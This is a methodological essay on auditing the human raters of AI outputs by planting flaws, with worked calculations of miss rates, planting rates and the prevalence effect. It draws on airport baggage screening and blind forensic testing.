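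The two requirements for golden questions also make sense under this model. Their answers must be certain because careful people disagree about uncertain questions, so a "wrong" answer is weak evidence of low effort. They must have the same format as ordinary questions because an annotator who can recognize them can work hard on them and neglect the rest. In the mixture formula, r is then close to 100%, so the audit measures only m_r.

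Choosing test questions because their answers are clear can make them unlike ordinary work. Liu and colleagues select golden questions with a reward model, taking the pairs of responses where the model is most confident about which one people prefer. On most of the six preference datasets they tested, the model agreed with the human choice in more than 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most confident. But these are probably also the easiest pairs, so annotators may do better on them than on ordinary ones even if they don't recognise them as tests.

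In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, 90 annotators recruited through Prolific, a platform for finding study participants, each chose the safer response in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were golden questions. Half of the annotators got disguised golden questions, and the others got the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select. Annotators knew that a bonus worth half their base pay depended on an attention check.

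| Golden questions | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, both golden questions right | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, at least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The wider gap for disguised questions is only modest evidence that disguise helps, because both gaps are less than one of the seven pairs per annotator. Someone who guessed on two disguised questions would also get both right a quarter of the time. And a sentence that gives away the answer is a much cruder clue than a well-made planted flaw would contain.

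### Large errors, small errors and omissions

Even if raters can't tell that a flaw was planted, the miss rate will be misleading if planted flaws are easier to catch than natural ones. In *EduPanel*, experts checking an AI's scores for teaching videos probably rarely recognized planted errors as planted, because they did not know that the researchers had altered any scores and the altered scores looked like all the others. Yet their catch rate depended heavily on the size of the error. On a five-point scale, they caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. The overall catch rate of 44% therefore reflects the mix of sizes that the researchers planted. The miss rate would have been 45% if they had planted only four-point errors and 71% if they had planted only two-point errors.

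The experts also caught scores that were too generous more often (51%) than scores that were too harsh (40%). These breakdowns are rough because there were only 26 planted errors.

Every planted error changed the AI's score by at least two points, but most of the AI's natural errors were smaller. The AI's unaltered scores differed from the reference score in 47% of cases, but by two points or more in only 8%. If smaller errors are harder to notice, the experts probably missed a larger share of the natural errors than of the planted ones. This is uncertain because a one-point difference can be a reasonable disagreement, and a single researcher settled the reference scores after reading the AI's comments.

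The researchers also dropped eight of the 34 errors they had planted, because the experts had no clear consensus on them or because they required knowledge from outside the video. These exclusions make the scoring fair, but they can remove the kinds of flaw that people miss. For example, one biology video placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of the cell cycle. All twelve experts accepted the explanation when they rated the video without the AI's help, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

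Two studies of AI reviewers show that how easily flaws are caught depends heavily on who makes them, though the scores may not carry over to human raters. The first errors Litvak planted in psychology papers were so basic that AI models caught nearly all of them. Litvak made the test harder partly by deleting text, such as a sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main outcome. A library of only inserted mistakes would have left out all seven errors that every system missed.

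Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 plant errors in machine-learning papers. Each model discarded errors that it judged too easy or could find itself, which left about 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT 5's. Other models then searched for the remaining errors. DeepSeek Reasoner found 39.3% of Gemini's errors and 28.3% of GPT 5's, and Grok 4 found 25.9% and 19.2%. Xi and colleagues could not tell whether GPT 5's errors were harder to find because it wrote subtler ones or because it discarded more of the easy ones.

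### Inserted bugs and natural bugs

A filter like this can also make planted flaws harder to catch than natural ones. This probably helps explain why people in McAleese and colleagues' 2024 comparison found inserted bugs harder to catch than ChatGPT's own, although the inserted bugs were also more severe on average.

But an earlier rater had already caught all the natural bugs in that comparison, so they were probably easier than most. Suppose half of all natural bugs are easy and half are hard, and raters miss 10% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. Raters then miss 45% of natural bugs overall. Out of 100 easy and 100 hard bugs, a first rater catches 90 easy ones and 20 hard ones. A second rater who reviews those 110 bugs will miss about 9 of the easy ones and 16 of the hard ones, or 23%. If the second rater missed 35% of inserted bugs, the inserted bugs would look harder than natural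 ones, even though they were easier than natural bugs overall.

Later studies avoid this problem and suggest the opposite, that planted flaws are easier to catch. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which again tested AI reviewers rather than humans, gave twelve of them code that describes computer chips. For each design, the reviewers saw a real bug from AI-written code and an artificial bug made by changing one element of correct code. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%), and ten of the twelve reviewers missed more of the real bugs. They rejected correct code about equally often in both conditions (22% and 21%), so the difference does not arise because they were more willing to reject code in one condition. One likely explanation is that an artificial bug changes a single visible symbol, while a bug in AI-written code sits among other code that the AI generated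 to look right.

Pădurean and colleagues studied people, but their evidence is about repairing bugs rather than noticing them. The 917 students in the course saw the AI's code unchanged when it failed its tests because of a natural bug. When the code was correct, the system showed them a version with an injected bug instead. Students could fix the code themselves or write a new prompt. When they saw the bug at the start of an exercise, their next attempt solved the problem for 89.9% of injected bugs but only 51.2% of natural ones. When they edited the code, the median change was 4 characters for injected bugs and 24 for natural ones.

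Pădurean and colleagues warn against concluding that injected bugs are inherently easier. The system injected bugs only after a student had written a prompt that produced correct code, whereas natural bugs often came from a prompt that described the task badly. The students also knew from the failed tests that something was wrong, and a rater usually doesn't know that. The results do show that injected bugs tend to be small and confined to one place, while natural ones can affect a program's whole approach.

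### One rater, two miss rates

An audit's miss rate is a weighted average over the types of flaw in its library. If a share w_t of the planted flaws is of type t and the rater misses a share m_t of those, the miss rate is the sum of w_t·m_t over all types.

Take a rater who misses 20% of factual errors and 60% of omissions:

| Share of factual errors | Share of omissions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
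| 75% | 25% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 25% | 75% | 50% |

The rater is the same in every row. If the auditor's planted flaws have the mix in the first row but natural flaws have the mix in the last, the audit will show a 30% miss rate when the rater actually misses 50% of natural flaws.

An auditor who knows the natural mix can correct this by weighting the miss rate measured for each type by that type's natural share: 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 60% = 50%. The corrected estimate is less precise when the library contains few flaws of a type that is common in natural outputs. With 150 planted factual errors and 50 planted omissions, the 95% interval is about ±6 points around the uncorrected 30% and about ±10 points around the corrected 50%.

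The natural mix of flaws is hard to measure because a count of caught flaws includes too few of the types that raters often miss. Out of 25 natural factual errors and 75 natural omissions, the rater in the example would catch 20 and 30, so omissions would seem to make up 60% of flaws instead of 75%. Litvak suggests dividing the number of caught flaws of each type by the share of that type that raters catch. Here, 20/0.8 gives 25 and 30/0.4 gives 75, the true mix. Litvak points out that the method fails if raters never catch a certain type. It also gives a wrong answer if planted omissions are easier to catch than natural ones, because the catch rates come from planted flaws.

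Even an auditor who knows the natural mix of flaws may have trouble reproducing it. *What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?* (2026) describes a tool that plants bugs in programs in proportion to how often students make them. In 16,000 generated programs, the shares of most bug types were within two percentage points of those in the students' work. But bugs involving the cut, a command that stops a Prolog program from looking for alternative solutions, made up 6.93% of the students' bugs and 1.30% of the planted ones. Reweighting the results to match the students' mix would count each planted cut bug about five times. A library of 100 flaws with the planted mix would contain only one or two cut bugs, so the reweighted catch rate would depend heavily on whether the rater happened to catch them.

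Reweighting also requires planted and natural flaws of the same type to be equally hard to catch. Suppose the planted factual errors are wrong dates and the natural ones are misread statistics. Weighting by type can't correct for a difference in difficulty between them, because both count as factual errors.

### What a higher planting rate adds

A low planting rate doesn't correct for an unrepresentative library of flaws. In the example, the audit will report 30% on average instead of 50%, whether the auditor plants flaws in 1% of outputs or in 20%.

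Planting more flaws, however, makes the wrong figure look more certain. The next table assumes 1,000 outputs and a rater who misses exactly 30% of the planted flaws.

| Planting rate | Planted flaws | Missed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 11% to 60% |
| 5% | 50 | 15 | 19% to 44% |
| 20% | 200 | 60 | 24% to 37% |

The true miss rate for natural flaws is 50%. Only the sparsest audit's interval includes it, and only because that interval is so wide. Planting more flaws narrows the interval around the miss rate for flaws in the library, which differs from the miss rate for natural flaws.

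Dense planting also requires more flaws. To avoid showing a rater the same flaw twice in 10,000 outputs, an auditor needs 100 flaws at a planting rate of 1% and 2,000 at 20%. Good flaws take work to make, and many attempts are unusable. Xi and colleagues started with 9,154 errors from GPT 5 and had 468 usable ones left after filtering and technical failures. An auditor who needs thousands of flaws will be tempted to plant whatever is quickest to make, such as a changed date or a flipped comparison in code. These flaws may resemble natural ones less than a small, carefully written set would.

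If the letter searches are a guide, frequent planting may also help raters only with the types of flaw in the library. Suppose it lowers the miss rate for factual errors from 20% to 10% but leaves the rate for omissions at 60%. If the library is 75% factual errors and 25% omissions, the reported miss rate falls from 30% to 22.5%. If natural flaws are 25% factual errors and 75% omissions, their miss rate falls only from 50% to 47.5%. The audit then underestimates the miss rate for natural flaws by 25 points, up from 20.

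The extra observations do help in one way, by letting the auditor measure each type of flaw separately. With the library's mix, 10 planted flaws would include only two or three omissions, but 200 would include 50. That is enough to make reweighting worthwhile if the auditor has a reasonable estimate of the natural mix.

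## Choosing a planting rate

A higher planting rate shrinks the sampling error but usually moves the rater further from ordinary working conditions. One formula can weigh the two errors against each other. Suppose the auditor wants the miss rate with no planting, and planted flaws are exactly as hard to catch as natural ones. If the rater reviews T outputs at a planting rate of s, then

mean squared error = m(1 − m)/(sT) + bias(s)²

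The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the target. Its first term is the squared standard error for a miss rate of m and sT planted flaws. In the second term, bias(s) is the prevalence shift, which is the gap between m and the miss rate with no planting. The square root of the two terms' sum is the total error, in percentage points.

### The best rate for one rater

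The auditor also needs a curve that shows how the miss rate changes with experienced prevalence. Nobody has published one for raters of AI outputs, so the curve used here is invented. On this curve, the rater misses 45% of flaws when 1% of outputs are flawed, and the miss rate falls by 5 percentage points each time experienced prevalence doubles. This is close to the signal detection model's prediction for a rater who shifts their criterion as much as the observers in the luggage experiment did.

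For 1,000 outputs, the formula gives these errors, in percentage points:

| Planting rate (s) | Miss rate under planting | Bias | Sampling error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 5 | 15 | 16 |
| 2% | 37% | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| 3% | 35% | 10 | 9 | 13 |
| 5% | 32% | 13 | 7 | 14 |
| 10% | 28% | 17 | 4 | 18 |
| 20% | 23% | 22 | 3 | 22 |

The best rate is about 2.5%, but the exact choice matters little. The total error stays within 1.5 points of its minimum at any rate from 1.5% to 5%.

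The 20% audit is the most misleading because the auditor would typically report a miss rate of 23%, give or take 6 points, when the rater misses 45% of flaws in unaudited work. The 1% audit has a larger sampling error, but the auditor can at least see from its wide confidence interval that the estimate is imprecise.

Even at the best rate, the estimate is typically off by 13 points. If the auditor needs to know one rater's miss rate to within 5 points, no planting rate will achieve that with 1,000 outputs.

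### The best rate for fifty raters

Suppose fifty such raters each review 1,000 outputs, and the auditor wants only their average miss rate. Pooling their results gives fifty times as many observations at any planting rate but leaves the bias unchanged.

| Planting rate (s) | Planted flaws, all raters | Bias | Sampling error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 100 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.4% | 200 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
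| 1% | 500 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| 3% | 1,500 | 9.9 | 1.2 | 10.0 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 21.9 | 0.4 | 21.9 |

The best rate is now about 0.4%, or four planted flaws per rater. Sampling error is so small in a large pooled audit that bias accounts for most of the error at all but the lowest rates.

As long as planted flaws are rarer than natural ones, the bias grows roughly in proportion to the planting rate, s. The best rate is then inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of outputs. With eight times as many outputs, the auditor should plant flaws at about half the rate, which still means planting about four times as many in total.

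The best rate depends on whether the audit judges one rater or the whole panel. At 0.4%, the panel's average is off by 4 points, but the estimate for any single rater has a total error of 25 points. At 2.5%, the best rate for one rater, the panel's average is off by 9 points. A developer who needs both estimates could audit most raters at the low rate and use a higher rate for the few whose individual scores matter.

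### Flatter curves and recognised flaws

The curve could be much flatter. If the rater shifts their criterion only as much as the radiologists did, the miss rate falls by about 2 points per doubling. If planting has no effect on the rater, the miss rate doesn't fall at all.

| Fall in miss rate per doubling | Best rate, one rater | Total error | Best rate, fifty raters | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
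| 5 points | 2.5% | 13 points | 0.4% | 4 points |
| 2 points | 8% | 8 points | 0.9% | 3 points |
| 0 points | As high as affordable | 3.5 points at 20% | As high as affordable | 0.5 points at 20% |

An auditor who doesn't know the slope can look for a rate that does reasonably well on several curves. For one rater and 1,000 outputs, 5% is a good choice, with a total error of 14 points on the steep curve and 9 on the moderate one, both close to the minimum. The same rate is a poor choice for the panel, where the error is 13 points on the steep curve and 5 on the moderate one.

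Planting could also make raters miss more flaws if they behave like the people who judged coloured dots without feedback. The best rate would be about the same, because the formula squares the bias and so its direction doesn't matter, but the audit would make raters look worse than they are.

The audit is also biased if raters recognise some planted flaws as tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes disguised test cases at the Houston Forensic Science Center, where analysts recognised 51 of 901 completed test cases as tests, or about 6%. If the invented rater recognised 6% of planted flaws and missed only 2% of those, the audit's miss rate would be 2.6 points too low even on a flat curve, and changing the planting rate would not correct it.

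The planting rate does matter if raters recognise planted flaws because they have seen them before. Suppose the auditor has only 20 flaws, and the rater recognises 60% of the repeated ones. On the steep curve, the best rate for 1,000 outputs is 2%, the highest rate at which no flaw has to be repeated. Planting at 5% would raise the total error from 14 points to 24.

### Longer audits and larger panels

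With ten times as many outputs, the best rate for one rater on the steep curve drops from 2.5% to 0.8%, and the total error from 13 points to 7. But at fifty minutes each, one rater would need more than four years to rate 10,000 outputs.

Planting flaws at a low rate across many raters is quicker, but it needs a larger library than the auditor might expect from the rate. At 0.4%, the auditor needs about 200 different flaws, one for each observation, to get the error in the table. Showing every rater the same four flaws would add a sampling error of about 12 points if flaws differ in difficulty as much as in the earlier example of a reused library.

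### Feedback, bursts and spacing

Withholding feedback probably flattens the curve, so auditors can plant flaws more often for the same bias. But raters then learn nothing from the flaws they miss, and the audit may do little to keep them interested. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes feedback as an important part of job motivation and a possible reason why planted threats improve detection at airports. A possible compromise is to give each rater their results only after the audit.

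Immediate feedback can also mislead people about an output they have just flagged. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, a screener who flagged a suspected threat learned at once whether the system had planted one. They warn that a screener who sees only planted threats may take the message "nothing planted here" to mean that the bag is safe. A rater who flags a natural flaw in an AI output could likewise conclude that the output is fine.

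Bursts of flawed outputs suit training better than measurement. Suppose the auditor puts all 50 planted flaws into one run of 100 outputs and plants none in the other 900. About half of the outputs in the burst are then flawed, and the steep curve predicts a miss rate of 17%, which is useless as an estimate of ordinary performance. The burst might make the rater more watchful afterwards, but Chen and Howe report that this effect fades within a few dozen trials. For a code reviewer who finishes ten outputs a day, that could be several days or much less, depending on whether the effect fades with the number of outputs or with time.

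Easier ways to keep people watchful have worked poorly. Peltier and Becker list making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs among the remedies that failed to raise detection of rare targets in the luggage experiments.

Scattered planting gives a better measurement because every planted flaw appears under similar conditions, but raters may recognize flaws planted too close together. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes how an employee of the Houston laboratory unknowingly put several test samples with nearly consecutive case numbers into one rack of thirty blood tubes, and the analyst quickly identified them. The laboratory now allows only one test sample per rack and spreads deliveries over more days.

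If raters learn that each batch contains at most one planted flaw, they can relax for the rest of the batch once they have found it. An auditor can avoid this by drawing the positions at random and moving a planted flaw only when it would land next to a similar one.

### Measuring the curve

An auditor who randomly assigns raters to different planting rates can measure the curve instead of assuming it. The software for this already exists in some settings. Supervisors can change how often Rapiscan Systems' airport X-ray equipment shows planted images, according to the manufacturer's page *Rapiscan Threat Image Projection*. The labelling platform in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* randomly split its users into four equal groups and limited each group to contests from one condition.

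Suppose that 40 of the 50 raters work at a planting rate of 1% and the other ten at 20%. On the steep curve, the first group misses 40.0% of planted flaws and the second misses 23.1%. Experienced prevalence is 0.99 doublings above its natural level in the first group and 4.38 doublings above it in the second. The slope is therefore

(40.0 − 23.1)/(4.38 − 0.99) ≈ 5.0 points per doubling

and extending the line back to no planting gives

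40.0 + 0.99 × 5.0 ≈ 45%

This is the rater's true miss rate without planting. The estimate has a standard error of about 3 points if all raters are equally good, or about 4 if their miss rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. That is about as precise as the best single-rate audit of the panel, but the auditor also learns how raters respond to planting, which can inform the design of the next audit.

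The calculation assumes that the miss rate falls by the same amount with each doubling. Testing this requires a third group. If a group at 5% missed 39% of planted flaws instead of the predicted 32%, the assumption would be wrong. The auditor also needs a rough idea of natural prevalence. An auditor who believed it was 2% when it was 1% would get an estimate of 43% instead of 45%, which is a tolerable error.

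This design requires 2,400 altered outputs, compared with 200 in the thin audit. The ten raters in the dense group may also judge their ordinary outputs differently from the other raters. If every rater worked at both rates, in random order, differences in skill would cancel out. But habits from the first period can carry over into the second, so the auditor would have to discard the results from just after the switch.

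### Adjusting a dense audit to natural prevalence

A correction to a dense audit's result is only as accurate as the curve used to make it. In the audit at 20%, the rater missed 23% of planted flaws. If planting has no effect, the miss rate without planting is also 23%. A slope of 2 points per doubling makes it 32%, and a slope of 5 points makes it 45%. If the rater adjusts their criterion as much as an ideal observer would, it is about 78%. The audit provides no evidence about which of these four estimates is right, and its error bars are narrow whichever one is. Borrowing a slope from visual search would hide this uncertainty, because slopes vary so much between experiments, especially with feedback. The auditor needs a curve measured on the same kind of output, with similar raters, flaws and feedback, and should include the uncertainty in the slope in the adjusted result.

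### Permanent planting

If the developer plants flaws in every batch from now on, the prevalence shift no longer counts as an error, and only the first term of the formula, the sampling error, remains. At a 5% planting rate, that error is about 7 points for one rater with 1,000 outputs and 1 point for the panel of fifty. The developer can choose the rate based on its cost and its effect on false alarms.

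Permanent planting also keeps raters' miss rate more stable when the AI system changes. Suppose a new system makes half as many errors, so natural prevalence falls from 1% to 0.5%. Without planting, raters' miss rate would rise by 5 points on the steep curve. With permanent planting at 5%, experienced prevalence would fall only from 5.95% to 5.48%, and the miss rate would rise by about half a point.

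The developer has to hold the rate steady and keep paying for new flaws. At a 5% rate, a rater who reviews 10,000 outputs a year needs 500 flaws a year. The airport studied by Buser and colleagues had about 1,000 threat images for each type of X-ray machine and replaced at least 10% of its planted images every year, but screeners still saw the same images repeatedly.

Permanent planting also doesn't make planted flaws resemble natural ones. Airports check this with covert tests, in which people try to smuggle real weapons or imitation bombs through security. Buser and colleagues analysed nearly 1,200 such tests and found that screeners who scored higher on planted threats also did better in the covert tests. However, the average hit rate in the covert tests was 79%, lower than for planted images. Buser and colleagues therefore advise against reading a score of 90% on planted threats as a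 90% chance of catching a real one. A developer could run a similar check by having specialists search a small sample of approved outputs for natural flaws.

### Rates in use

Airports usually plant threats in 1% to 4% of bags, according to Buser and colleagues. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* mentions a field study with a rate of 4%, which it notes is still higher than the rate of real threats. Airports plant threats to make them less rare, to give screeners feedback and to measure performance. *Threat Image Projection*, an archived page from the US Transportation Security Administration, also lists keeping officers attentive and planning their training as reasons.

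Real bombs are so rare that nearly every bomb an airport screener sees is planted. Planted bombs would still be far more common than real ones if airports cut the planting rate from 3% to 1%, so the cut wouldn't let them measure performance under natural conditions. If they plant bombs permanently, they at least measure performance under the conditions in which screeners work.

Labelling platforms plant more densely, mostly for practical reasons. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 test questions per job, because a larger stock lets the job finish sooner. It also recommends equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. If one item in every five to ten is a test question and half of those contain a flaw, the planting rate is 5% to 10%. If flaws occur naturally in 1% of items, contributors would see six to eleven times as many flaws as they would without planting. Having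 equal numbers of each answer stops people from passing by always giving the same one, but it makes the results a poor guide to how often they miss flaws when flaws are rare. Appen also uses test questions to teach, and shows contributors a written explanation whenever they get one wrong.

The Houston laboratory aims for disguised test cases to make up 5% of each section's monthly casework. Hundl and colleagues explain that this rate doesn't overburden the sections and should eventually provide enough cases to calculate error rates. They don't cite the prevalence effect as a reason, and it matters less there. A toxicology test case is a blood sample with a known alcohol level, much like the samples analysts see every day, so adding more doesn't make a rare kind of sample common.

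The same 5% rate gives very different amounts of evidence depending on the caseload. In 2018, it meant 30 test cases a month for the section that identifies seized drugs, 14 for toxicology and one for firearms. After a year without errors, the drugs section could put its error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, but the firearms section could only put it below 22%. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 firearms test cases in five and a half years. None had an unsatisfactory result, but the error rate could still be as high as 6%. The examiners also called 40% of the comparisons inconclusive even though the correct answer was a definite match or non-match. Someone auditing the raters of AI outputs would likewise have to decide how to score a rater's "not sure" on a planted flaw.

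The laboratory encourages analysts to report suspected tests. According to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma*, the director gives a $10 gift card for a correct report and collects $1 for a wrong one. The reports have helped make later tests more realistic. Analysts noticed that the handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, and that the fingerprints on a crowbar were where nobody would hold it.

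The reward makes it worthwhile to report any case with more than a one-in-eleven chance of being a test. If 5% of cases are tests, any clue that doubles the odds is enough. Hundl and colleagues say that the reward made analysts hyperaware of the programme. Given the same incentive, raters of AI outputs might focus on looking for signs of a test, so it may be safer to ask them about suspicious outputs after the audit.

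### What planting costs in rater time

Because ratings of altered outputs can't go into training, a rater has to review 1,000/(1 − s) outputs to produce 1,000 usable ratings at a planting rate of s:

| Planting rate (s) | Outputs to review | Extra hours at 50 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,010 | 8 |
| 5% | 1,053 | 44 |
| 20% | 1,250 | 208 |

If, to measure false alarms, the auditor also uses 5% of the queue for outputs already known to be sound, a 5% audit takes 93 extra hours instead of 44.

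For the panel of fifty, a low planting rate wastes fewer ratings, takes less rater time and is more accurate. Planting flaws in 0.4% of the 50,000 outputs reviewed makes 200 ratings unusable and takes about 170 hours of rater time. Planting them in 5% makes 2,500 ratings unusable and takes about 2,100 hours, and the total error on the steep curve rises from 4 points to 13.

Planting flaws can also slow raters' other reviews. In Chen and Howe's letter experiment, people working with catch trials took 22.8 seconds on average to decide that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under ordinary double reading. The effect should be smaller at less extreme planting rates. Still, if planting flaws in 5% of outputs made a code reviewer 5% slower, 1,000 reviews would take another 42 hours, almost as long as reviewing the outputs with planted flaws.

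Preparing the flaws also takes staff time. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like theirs, with about 70 test cases a month, needs at least two full-time staff. Editing an error into a text should be quicker than faking physical evidence, but the edited text still needs checking. All the unexpected results in Houston came from mistakes in preparation. In one case, staff accidentally contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, which the analyst correctly detected. If an auditor makes a similar mistake when planting a flaw, a competent rater may get the blame.

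### Matching the rate to the purpose

A handful of obvious planted flaws in 1,000 outputs is enough to catch a negligent rater. If an attentive rater misses 5% of such flaws, the chance of missing three in a row is about 1 in 8,000, while someone who approves everything unread will miss all three. Obvious flaws won't show how well an attentive rater does on subtle ones.

Fifty planted flaws per rater are too few to reliably rank two raters whose miss rates differ by 10 percentage points. With 200 per rater, the auditor would mistake the worse rater for the better one no more than about 2% of the time, as long as planting affects both raters equally. If each rater reviews 1,000 outputs, that is a reason to plant flaws in 20% of them.

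In the table below, the rates for estimating reliability come from the steep and moderate curves, with 1,000 outputs per rater and natural prevalence at 1%. The rate for keeping raters alert follows airport practice, since no experiment has found the best rate for AI outputs.

| Purpose | Planting rate | Design | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching negligence | 0.3% to 1% | A few obvious flaws at random positions | No information about subtle flaws |
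| Ranking raters | 10% to 20% | The same new flaws for every rater, no feedback, and a check of the order at a lower rate | Scores too good for unaudited work |
| Estimating a panel's reliability on rare flaws | 0.4% to 1% | Many raters, about 200 or more different flaws, no feedback | No usable scores for individuals |
| Estimating one rater's reliability on rare flaws | 2% to 8% | The longest audit that is affordable, no feedback | Errors of about 8 to 13 points |
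| Keeping raters alert | 1% to 4% | Permanent planting with feedback, varied flaws and some outputs known to be sound | Scores valid only while planting continues |
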